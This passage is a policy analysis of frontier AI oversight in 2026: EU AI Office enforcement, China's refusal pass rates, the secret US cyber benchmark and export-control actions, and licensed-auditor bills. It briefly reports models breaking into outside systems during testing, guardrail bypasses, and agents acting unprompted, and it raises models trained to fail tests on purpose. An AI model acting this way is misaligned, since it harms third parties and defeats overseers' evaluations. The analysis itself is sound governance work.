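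*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the European Commission broad powers to test AI models. The Commission can ask for a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can make the company switch off logging so it can't watch the evaluation. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing, but must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight points to a breach.

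The European Commission has so far preferred dialogue to formal enforcement. Its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogue with companies as "a first tool of choice", with formal powers in reserve. On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, titled "Simple request for information", a title Mätzler describes as optimistic in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office also asked companies whose models pose systemic risk about their duties under Article 55, which include evaluating models and reducing those risks.

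By 1 September the Commission had written to more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Such letters come before any formal investigation. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission asked leading developers how they protect models from theft, by people or by other AI systems, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked what access they give outside evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations. These questions concern procedure, and a harder case will come when the AI Office thinks that a company has followed its procedure perfectly but set its threshold too high.

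The first dispute may instead be about whether the Act covers incidents during testing. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the AI Office's response to incidents that summer, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems while being tested. The office is investigating both companies, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Code covers development as well as release, but it is voluntary and can't extend the law.

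Staffing may limit what the office can do. Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety in the months before enforcement began. The chairs of the safety chapter had called for 100 staff in the safety unit alone, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. When they drafted the chapter, they also assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. If the compute threshold stays the same and the number of models above it climbs into the hundreds, the office will have many more reports to read than the drafters planned for. A panel of 60 independent scientists can help, but only by advising.

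### China's pass rates

China has put pass rates in a standard, which the European drafters avoided doing. Its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a first version, TC260-003, in February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but regulators rely on it when they decide whether to register a generative AI service for public use, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot in China has little choice but to follow it.

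Under GB/T 45654-2025, the company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and checks a sample of the model's answers, at least 90% of which must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it ought to answer. The 5% limit is sensible because a model that refused everything would pass the 95% test. It also makes explicit the trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much, which the European Code leaves to each company.

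The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first is content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to subvert state power or undermine national unity. The others are discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of people's rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. The pass rates therefore cover what a chatbot says to the public and don't measure whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a power company's network.

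A percentage threshold suits harms such as insults better than harms such as dangerous instructions. A chatbot that gives an insulting answer to one question in twenty does roughly a twentieth of the harm of one that always does. But an attacker who wants dangerous instructions needs only one good answer and can keep asking. If a model refuses each dangerous request with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, someone who asks ten times has about a 40% chance of getting an answer. xAI's limit of 1 in 20 has the same problem.

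China's fixed figures also leave the company more freedom than they appear to, because it assembles the question bank itself, within rules on size and coverage. An easy bank makes for a high score, although regulators also run their own tests. The European Code sets neither a pass mark nor the questions, but it is far stricter about how the company conducts its tests.

### Objections and replies

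The most obvious objection is that standards take too long. EN 18286 took more than three years to go from the Commission's request to citation in the Official Journal, and it covers management procedures, which change slowly. By comparison, OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model.

Defenders can point out that the Code took only nine months to draft. CEN and CENELEC have also tried to speed up, agreeing in October 2025 that the most delayed AI drafts could skip the final vote if they did well enough in the public comment round. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter proposed regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. But two years is a long time for a test score to stay useful. Standards are better suited to things that change slowly, such as how to report an evaluation or what makes an evaluator independent.

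A second complaint is that negotiated texts are vague. A text that companies, campaigners and governments can all accept tends to be full of words like "appropriate" and "adequate", because each side can read its own meaning into them. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report devoted to interpreting one of the safety chapter's ten commitments, which concerns who within a company is responsible for risk. The report includes a detailed checklist for a single measure.

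Loose wording lets a regulator ask for more as knowledge improves, and the Code tells readers to interpret it in light of its purpose. The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories that works on applying the Code consistently. But this flexibility undermines the promise of legal certainty, because a company can't be sure that its safety margin is "appropriate" until the AI Office has decided what the word means, and by then its model may be on the market.

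The most serious objection is that private bodies end up writing public law. CEN and CENELEC are not elected, and their members sell the standards. One member, DIN, charged at least €149.80 for the draft of EN 18286. Supporters reply in part that the process has public checks. The consumer organisation ANEC helped draft EN 18286 from the beginning, as CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) notes. The Commission decides what to request and can refuse to cite the result. If the standards bodies fail to deliver, the AI Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself.

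The rest of the reply comes from three rulings by the EU Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over faulty building material in Ireland, the Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, so the Court can interpret it. *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (2022) concerned the ISO method that EU law prescribed for measuring cigarette emissions. A machine smokes the cigarettes, and campaigners argued that the readings were too low because smokers' fingers and lips cover tiny holes in the filter that the machine leaves open. The Court ruled that a standard the EU has not published in the Official Journal can't bind the public at large, though it can bind manufacturers who have access to it through their national standards bodies.

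The third case was about whether the public could read the standards. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for four standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission had refused, citing copyright. In March 2024 the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, since people need to see a standard to know whether a product meets it. The ruling gave the non-profits access through the Commission but did not require the standards bodies to stop selling their texts.

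For frontier models, though, access to the standard would not be enough. Anyone can already read the Code of Practice for free, but the thresholds are in the companies' own frameworks. The AI Office receives those frameworks in full, but the Code requires companies to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

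## The view that security agencies should set the threshold, partly in secret

Under the European Code, companies write the thresholds and the regulator reads them. The state can instead write both the test and the threshold, and give the job to agencies used to keeping secrets. The United States began doing this for cyberattacks in June 2026.

### Why keep a test secret

Publishing a good test of dangerous abilities can give attackers useful material. To find out whether a model can break into a power company, for example, testers need a realistic copy of such a company's network, with flaws like those in the real one, and a record of the attacks that work.

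Publishing a test also makes it less accurate. Published questions end up in training data, and a model may then remember the answers instead of working them out. A company that wanted a low score could also train the model to fail those questions while keeping the underlying ability. Unpublished test material is common in less sensitive areas too. NIST, the US standards agency, grades models on "exclusive data" in its AI Technology Evaluation, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

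Security agencies also know things that companies don't. Suppose an agency has learned that a hostile group can get into hospital networks but always sets off alarms when it tries to move from one machine to the next. A model that is only fairly good at that step could be very dangerous, but a company looking at the same score would see no reason to worry. The agency would set a low threshold for that skill, but it couldn't explain why without revealing what it knew about the group.

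The risks of leaks and of training for the test are good reasons to hide the questions but weak reasons to hide the threshold. OpenAI already publishes a description of the cyber abilities it considers critical, and an attacker seems to gain little from reading it. Only the argument from intelligence supports a secret threshold, and only for the part that depends on the intelligence.

### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

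President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to create a secret test and a voluntary arrangement for using it. The lead agencies were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is the country's electronic intelligence service, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.

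Section 3(a) calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to assess advanced cyber capabilities, and for a threshold above which a model becomes a *covered frontier model*. The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see its model's results.

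Under Section 3(b), a developer that takes part can ask whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which it can help choose. These partners get the model early so that they can find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure. The public may therefore wait longer than 30 days. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it over concerns that it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

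Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The classified threshold only determines which models are covered. Section 3 contains no acceptance threshold, so it doesn't establish what result would make a model too dangerous to release. It also doesn't specify what happens after the 30 days. The Brennan Center points out that if the NSA still has doubts by then and the company doesn't, the company can apparently release the model, though it would risk a backlash. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so Larch, the hypothetical virology model, could score 100% on its biology questions without becoming a covered model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to take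 part or if 30 days proved too short to find the problems.

### The export-control order of 12 June

The government intervened in two releases before the test or the framework was due. The first involved Anthropic, which in April had announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company shared it only with the US government and a few dozen trusted organisations. After showing the government Fable 5, Anthropic released it to the public in June. The law firm HSF Kramer describes Fable 5 as essentially Mythos with safety guardrails.

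On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of Fable's users were US citizens, so it switched off both models worldwide. The government had never used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model.

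The reported reason was that people could bypass Fable's guardrails and use it to prepare cyberattacks. The Brennan Center wrote that the government had apparently acted on a tip from another company. The government published no criteria for the decision and no defined path to reinstatement, which De Mooy (2026) criticized in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. The NSA's benchmark could hardly have helped. It wasn't due for another seven weeks, and it was to be a capability evaluation, while the worry about Fable's guardrails called for a safeguard evaluation, which section 3 doesn't mention.

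Anthropic negotiated instead of going to court. On 26 June the government let a limited set of vetted users back into Mythos 5, and on 30 June, 18 days after the order, it lifted the controls on both models. One customer, the legal technology company Legion, did sue, alleging that the order had harmed its business by cutting off its staff in Canada.

The government has a reasonable defence. If officials believe that a model already on sale can help attackers, they can't wait for a benchmark that is still being designed. Even the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which strongly attacks the administration's approach, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over limits on military use of its models. Allies of the administration denied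 that the two were connected, and without a stated standard outsiders had no good way to check.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone. On 26 June, the day Anthropic's vetted users regained access to Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was starting with a "limited preview for a small group of trusted partners" and had told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to press reports cited by the Center for American Progress.

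This time the government issued no public order and stated no standard. HSF Kramer cites reports that officials wanted time to evaluate "certain security concerns". The officials didn't explain what result would have settled those concerns, or why 12 days was enough. De Mooy notes that nobody outside the government knew when the review period had started, what would have justified extending it, or what would have happened when it ended.

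The delay was formally voluntary, since OpenAI agreed to it. The Center for American Progress calls the system de facto licensing, because the government had just taken a rival's models offline when OpenAI agreed. The Center infers this pressure from the timing, but HSF Kramer, which advises companies on such risks, also warns that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky to stay out of the system.

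These two cases, which critics often cite against secret thresholds, are better evidence of what happens when there is no threshold at all. A classified threshold might even have restrained officials, if someone could have checked whether they applied it equally to both companies.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline and decided not to publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that on 4 August the White House went through the framework with a selected group that also included Microsoft.

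Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). They said the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. "National security risks" is also broader than the cyber abilities in the order, so it might cover a model like Larch after all. During the 30 days, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration review the model. They encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes sense because testing an early version may not reveal much about the one the public gets.

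The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. This is an odd gap in a security policy, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already copied, whereas the government could get Fable 5 switched off in an afternoon. A day after the meetings, the headline of The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

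The NSA has a leading role in the testing. In August, one of its top officials said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

#### The lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked four federal bodies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued on 1 September, and also sought the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the scheme (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that the executive order classifies only the benchmarking method, not the framework around it. The memorandum also quotes a White House official who told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

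The first result was 132 pages from the White House science office, nearly all of them blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) shows the first 20 pages. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

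On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which totalled 60 pages. It did have to list them, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through the list. The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. The government withheld it partly under the exemption for national security secrets, and warned in its letter of "grave damage to national security". This is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August.

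Another 28 records are messages to AI companies, nearly all emails, identifying the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model early. The first is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited preview and five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were treating at least one model as covered before they had completed the rules. The government says it is withholding these messages because the partners come from confidential customer lists. This suggests that companies propose partners from among their own clients.

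Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by early November, and no further release had come to light by early December.

### Objections to the secret threshold

One objection is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this leaves nobody outside the process with the right expertise to catch errors. For example, if the benchmark badly overstated how well models attack real networks, only the people who built it would be in a position to notice. The order requires the director to consult CISA, but according to the Brennan Center, the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

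Developers also can't tell in advance whether the rules apply to them. Two months after the framework was finished, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the set of covered models among the unknowns. The order partly addresses this by letting developers ask the government about a model they are building. That works for a company that already talks to the NSA, but it is less useful to a start-up deciding whether to spend $50 million on a training run. The start-up needs to know before it starts whether the model will face a month of review and perhaps a staged release.

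The third complaint is about competition. More than 25 organisations, from the Center for American Progress to the free-market group Americans for Prosperity, argued in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that a framework shared only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and encourage regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the White House generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its briefings. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that in August much of the industry didn't know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were.

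The competition argument is strongest for companies that are about to catch up with the leaders. Firms with much weaker models probably won't face review, and open-source developers are currently exempt. But those developers can't read the exemption, so they can't tell how firm it is or whether a small change to their release plans would disqualify them.

The choice of partners may matter more commercially than the threshold. De Mooy writes that roughly 100 organisations had early access in August, with no published criteria for joining them. A bank with early access can start patching its systems weeks before a rival without it.

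### Secret questions and public criteria

Many critics accept part of the case for secrecy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". A group of senators also asked for an unclassified explanation of current policy, with a classified annex if necessary, in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by Senator Schiff's office. They argued that clear standards would strengthen national security by preserving the incentive to build and use American models.

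De Mooy offers the most detailed version of this compromise, modelled on export controls. For decades, the US government has published the encryption key lengths and computer speeds at which its controls begin, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Under her proposal, it would likewise publish the AI abilities that trigger a review but keep the test itself secret. The review would have a time limit, after which the company could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power. The government would give written reasons for each decision, allow appeals, and publish yearly figures on how many models it had reviewed and with what results.

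The analogy with encryption is imperfect, since anyone can read off the length of a key but a company can only estimate how its model will do on a test it hasn't seen. Still, given a public criterion such as "can take over a well-defended company network without human help", a company could build its own practice network, see how its model does, and plan for a review if the result is close. The NSA would keep its own network and the exact score that counts as a pass secret, so that nobody could train a model to land just below that score.

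Public criteria wouldn't show whether the NSA was applying them correctly. To address this, Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would bring in federally funded research centres such as MITRE's and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings and experienced cybersecurity staff and don't depend on AI companies for money. The centres would assess the models, while the agencies would keep the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, so that a water utility, for example, could see whether it qualified.

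These centres would be independent of the developers but less independent of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors and already has contracts with them. They could catch a technical mistake, but they would be badly placed to resist pressure to favour one company. Reporting to Congress or review by a judge would protect better against such pressure. Several bills in Congress would write the whole process into law.

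### Testing without the power to block

The British government has chosen a more open approach, with less compulsion. Its AI Security Institute, part of the technology ministry, tests frontier models with the developers' agreement. It publishes many of its results, including how far models get when they attack simulated company networks. Readers can learn that a new model got further than the last one without seeing the network it attacked. If the institute found a model alarming, it could warn ministers, the developer and the public, but it couldn't block the release.

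The American counterpart, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), can't block a release either. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release, but these did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company. CAISI did publish evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, most recently in May 2026.

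Days after Trump signed the June order, the press reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) asked the administration to let CAISI keep publishing where possible. Budd, a Republican, praised the NSA's expertise and supported its role, but argued that open findings help other researchers and steer American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. Secrecy can also weaken security if, for example, a hospital picks a vulnerable model because nobody was allowed to warn it.

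CAISI has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and has kept some public role. In October it joined the NSA and CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government, for companies whose AI agents take serious actions that nobody told them to take (NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026)). But under the June order, NIST is only consulted on the cyber benchmark.

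CAISI and the bureau that took Anthropic's models offline are both part of the Commerce Department. In June 2026, the bureau could stop a model without publishing any test, while CAISI could test models but had no power to stop them.

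## The view that licensed outside auditors should do the checking

AI companies know how to test frontier models but have a stake in the results, and few government agencies have the expertise. Supporters of licensed auditors would therefore hand the checking to a new private profession. The government would choose an outcome, such as a very low chance that a model helps anyone carry out a mass-casualty attack, and license private bodies to check whether developers achieve it. Those bodies would compete to find the best methods and would lose their licences if their methods failed. Bills in Congress call such a body an *independent verification organisation*, or IVO.

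### Regulatory markets

The idea goes back to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) by Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. They proposed that governments require AI companies to buy regulatory services from a licensed private regulator. In a 2023 follow-up, they argued that legislatures lack the specialist knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules, while companies that regulate themselves aren't accountable to the public. In a regulatory market, elected governments would set the goals and private regulators would work out how to reach them.

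Clark and Hadfield used commercial drones as an example. Suppose a government allows no more than one injury per million drone flights. One private regulator might make its customers test their drones against images doctored to confuse them, while another might monitor flights as they happen. The first regulator would lose its licence if its customers injured too many people. If the second kept people just as safe at a lower cost, it would win more customers. The government would have to count the injuries, but it wouldn't need to know in advance which method was better.

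Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies overseen by the government would certify developers that opted in, and certification would protect those developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This protection would give companies a reason to join, but if a body certified a developer too easily, victims of such misuse would be less able to sue that developer for the harm.

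Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs, stays closer to the original. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes" in place of fixed rules.

### The Illinois law

Illinois has passed the first US state law requiring outside audits of frontier developers. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) passed the state's House unanimously in 2026 with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. It had not yet taken effect in July, when *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) compared it with the federal proposals.

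Under SB 315, the developer chooses and pays its own auditor, who must have "demonstrated competence" and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The auditor checks whether the developer has kept to its own safety framework. Nobody licenses the auditors, so SB 315 doesn't create a regulatory market.

Outside audits would catch some real failures. An auditor could have found the late tests and missing elicitation techniques that Anthropic once disclosed, even if the company had kept quiet about them. But judging whether a threshold is sensible is outside the auditor's job. Suppose the developer of Larch, the hypothetical virology model, has set its threshold at 65%. Larch scores 62%, so the company releases it without extra filters. The company passes its audit because the auditor confirms that it ran the promised test and recorded the score correctly.

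Bullock thinks SB 315 is well designed for a state law, but he expects its audits to get weaker over time because auditors will compete to cause their customers the least trouble. The law gives no state agency explicit power to write rules that would stop them. In his view, companies would be discouraged from hiring an auditor who approves everything mainly by the risk of a lawsuit, which would come only after something had gone wrong and might not come at all.

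### The federal bills

In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have given CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, $100 million a year and the power to license IVOs. The IVOs would have judged whether a developer's precautions were adequate, as well as whether it had followed its own policy. In exchange, the draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought the block on state laws made it harmful overall.

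He also found a gap in its enforcement. CAISI could penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor or withholding records, but the developer might not have to act on the auditor's advice. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, a Trahan aide said the final bill would require companies to do exactly what the IVO considered necessary.

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents it in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) as a way to concentrate oversight on the largest developers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains two kinds of check, one similar to the Illinois audit and one much more ambitious.

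| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act: annual audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, but not yet in force in July 2026 | Bill | Bill |
| Companies covered | The largest developers | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years |
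| Who licenses the auditor | Nobody | Nobody | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post |
| What the auditor checks | Whether the company followed its own framework | Whether the company followed its own framework | Whether the company's framework and precautions are adequate |
| Standard | The company's framework | The company's framework, which must meet federal minimum requirements | Whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk |

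A company that broke its own framework could be fined up to $1 million a day under the FRONTIER Act, because the bill makes following the framework a legal duty.

#### How an IVO would work

The licensing process is close to what Clark and Hadfield proposed. An applicant submits a plan setting out the benchmarks and methods it would use, how it would get developers to fix problems, and how it would keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary can grant a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. The government therefore approves the tests but does not have to design them, although the Under Secretary must also set minimum requirements for all assessments.

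Each very large developer then hires an IVO and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The IVO also reviews models that the company uses only internally. At least every six months, it sends a report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The company has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommendations, and the IVO has another seven to state whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. If the IVO later learns something that invalidates its earlier conclusion, it must report that within a week.

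The IVO has to decide whether the company has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as precautions good enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Information that people can already find in a similar form elsewhere doesn't count towards the risk, unless the other source is an AI model of the same general kind. Larch's developer therefore probably couldn't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a free chatbot gives it too.

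This standard sets no maximum level of risk, so a company can justify a more dangerous model by making it more useful. It also depends on numbers that nobody can measure well. Suppose one IVO estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that someone uses Larch to start an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, for an expected toll of ten deaths a year. If the IVO thinks that Larch will save 50 lives a year by speeding up vaccine research, Larch passes. If a second IVO puts the chance at 1 in 1,000, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year and Larch fails. Both IVOs could be competent and honest, and the developer would be free to hire the first.

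#### What happens on a failure

If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. After making a written finding, the Secretary can suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company. The order must state the conditions for lifting it. The government gave Anthropic no such conditions when it made the company switch off its models in June.

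The consequences are less clear if the precautions are inadequate but disaster isn't imminent. The July bill falls short of what the aide had promised. Its section on IVOs lets the government fine a company up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond to a report, but it doesn't plainly require the company to carry out the IVO's recommendations. The Under Secretary can write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. Without such rules, a company could publish the IVO's criticism, explain why it disagreed, and continue as before.

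An IVO can lose its licence if it misleads the government, departs from its plan, loses its independence or lets its methods become obsolete. It can also lose it if models it has verified turn out not to meet the standard, unless it spotted the problem and the developer ignored its advice. This exception is sensible because it rewards an IVO for giving its customer bad news.

However, the bill makes IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they have assessed, unless victims can prove that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. That fits badly with Freedman's promise of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. The damages from one disaster could far exceed what an auditing firm could pay, so few firms would take the work without some protection. But the immunity leaves losing the licence as almost the only penalty for careless work, and any competition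 for customers may well encourage auditors to be less careful.

By December 2026, Trahan had revised the bill. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the new version sets no binding federal safety standards and would not override stronger state laws. The Foundation for American Innovation explained that the July version would have overridden state rules on third-party auditing. Under the new version, Illinois could keep its audits and add to them. Transformer mentions auditor accreditation, safety standards and mandatory outside testing of models as possible next steps for the states.

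### Proposals that leave the decision with government

Two other federal proposals would have government officials do more of the checking. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when unintended actions by their models harm third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Neither these proposals nor the FRONTIER Act had become law by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's December article.

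A person can support both outside monitors and government approval. In September, Schiff (2026) praised the suggestion to put "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and wanted a law to require them (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

The proposals differ in who would choose the threshold. Under SB 315, the developer does. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the developer would write thresholds into its framework, but an IVO would judge whether they were good enough, using methods approved by the Under Secretary. Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator would in practice set the threshold through what it required before approving a release. The SAFE AI draft would also give government more influence over the choice, because its evaluators would see the evidence first-hand and its officials could limit the growth of capabilities.

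The two systems also differ in what happens when the government does not act. A company under the IVO system can release its model unless the government stops it, so a slow or timid regulator lets dangerous models through. An approval system requires the government's permission before release, so the same regulator holds up safe models. Critics of approval also worry about giving officials that much power. Transformer reports that Ball has criticised even the voluntary testing programme that President Trump ordered in June, because he thinks it prepares the way for licensing models.

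OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation takes a position between the two. It calls for mandatory CAISI evaluations of the most capable models, but would not let CAISI approve or block a release. It also relies on private assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) questions whether using private assessors is worthwhile. There are only about five frontier developers, and the institute suggests that the government could assess them faster and more independently than a private profession built from scratch.

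The small number of developers is also a problem for a regulatory market. An accounting firm with hundreds of clients can survive losing one over an honest report, but an IVO with two clients would lose half its business and have only three other developers to approach. The FRONTIER Act takes some account of this risk by calling for annual reports from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, on how many IVOs there are and how independent they remain.

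### What an auditor can audit against

A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against detailed rules, such as those for when a sale counts as revenue. No comparable rulebook exists for frontier AI. If the auditor uses the AI company's own framework instead, the company sets the standards it is judged by. The auditors that six companies promised the White House will have the same problem.

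Auditing against a company's own framework can reward vagueness. It is much easier to show that a developer has broken a promise to test a model for 20 days with named tools than a promise to do "appropriate testing". Bullock notes that xAI complied with California's transparency law by publishing a framework that describes its practices only briefly and in general terms. An auditor would find it hard to show that xAI had broken such a framework. The minimum requirements in the FRONTIER Act would help if the Under Secretary made them specific.

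Supporters of auditing can reply that a profession can start work without a complete standard and develop one through practice. Financial auditing developed partly in this way. In 1938, investigators discovered that much of the inventory listed in the accounts of McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, did not exist. Its auditors had approved the accounts without checking the inventory in person, which was normal at the time. The following year, the profession made such checks a standard procedure.

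The FRONTIER Act would help IVOs learn in a similar way. Suppose one IVO discovers that letting a model make ten attempts at each virology question reveals abilities that a single attempt misses. It describes the method in its report, the Under Secretary adds it to the minimum requirements, and every other IVO has to adopt it. Within a few years the government could have a detailed standard based on methods that auditors had actually used. This is a good answer to the complaint that auditors have no established methods, and a reason it may be worth starting with imperfect audits.

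The reply works less well for the threshold. McKesson's auditors learned of their mistake because the stock was missing from the warehouse, and a government can count drone injuries to find which private regulator has the worst record. But AI catastrophes should be so rare that a bad IVO could go years without one. Suppose a careless IVO oversees five models, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, while a careful rival with five models keeps the chance to 0.1% per model. After five years, the careless IVO would still have about a 78% chance of having had no catastrophe, compared with 98% for its rival. The government could rarely tell them apart by results, so it would have to judge their methods, which regulatory markets were supposed to spare it from doing.

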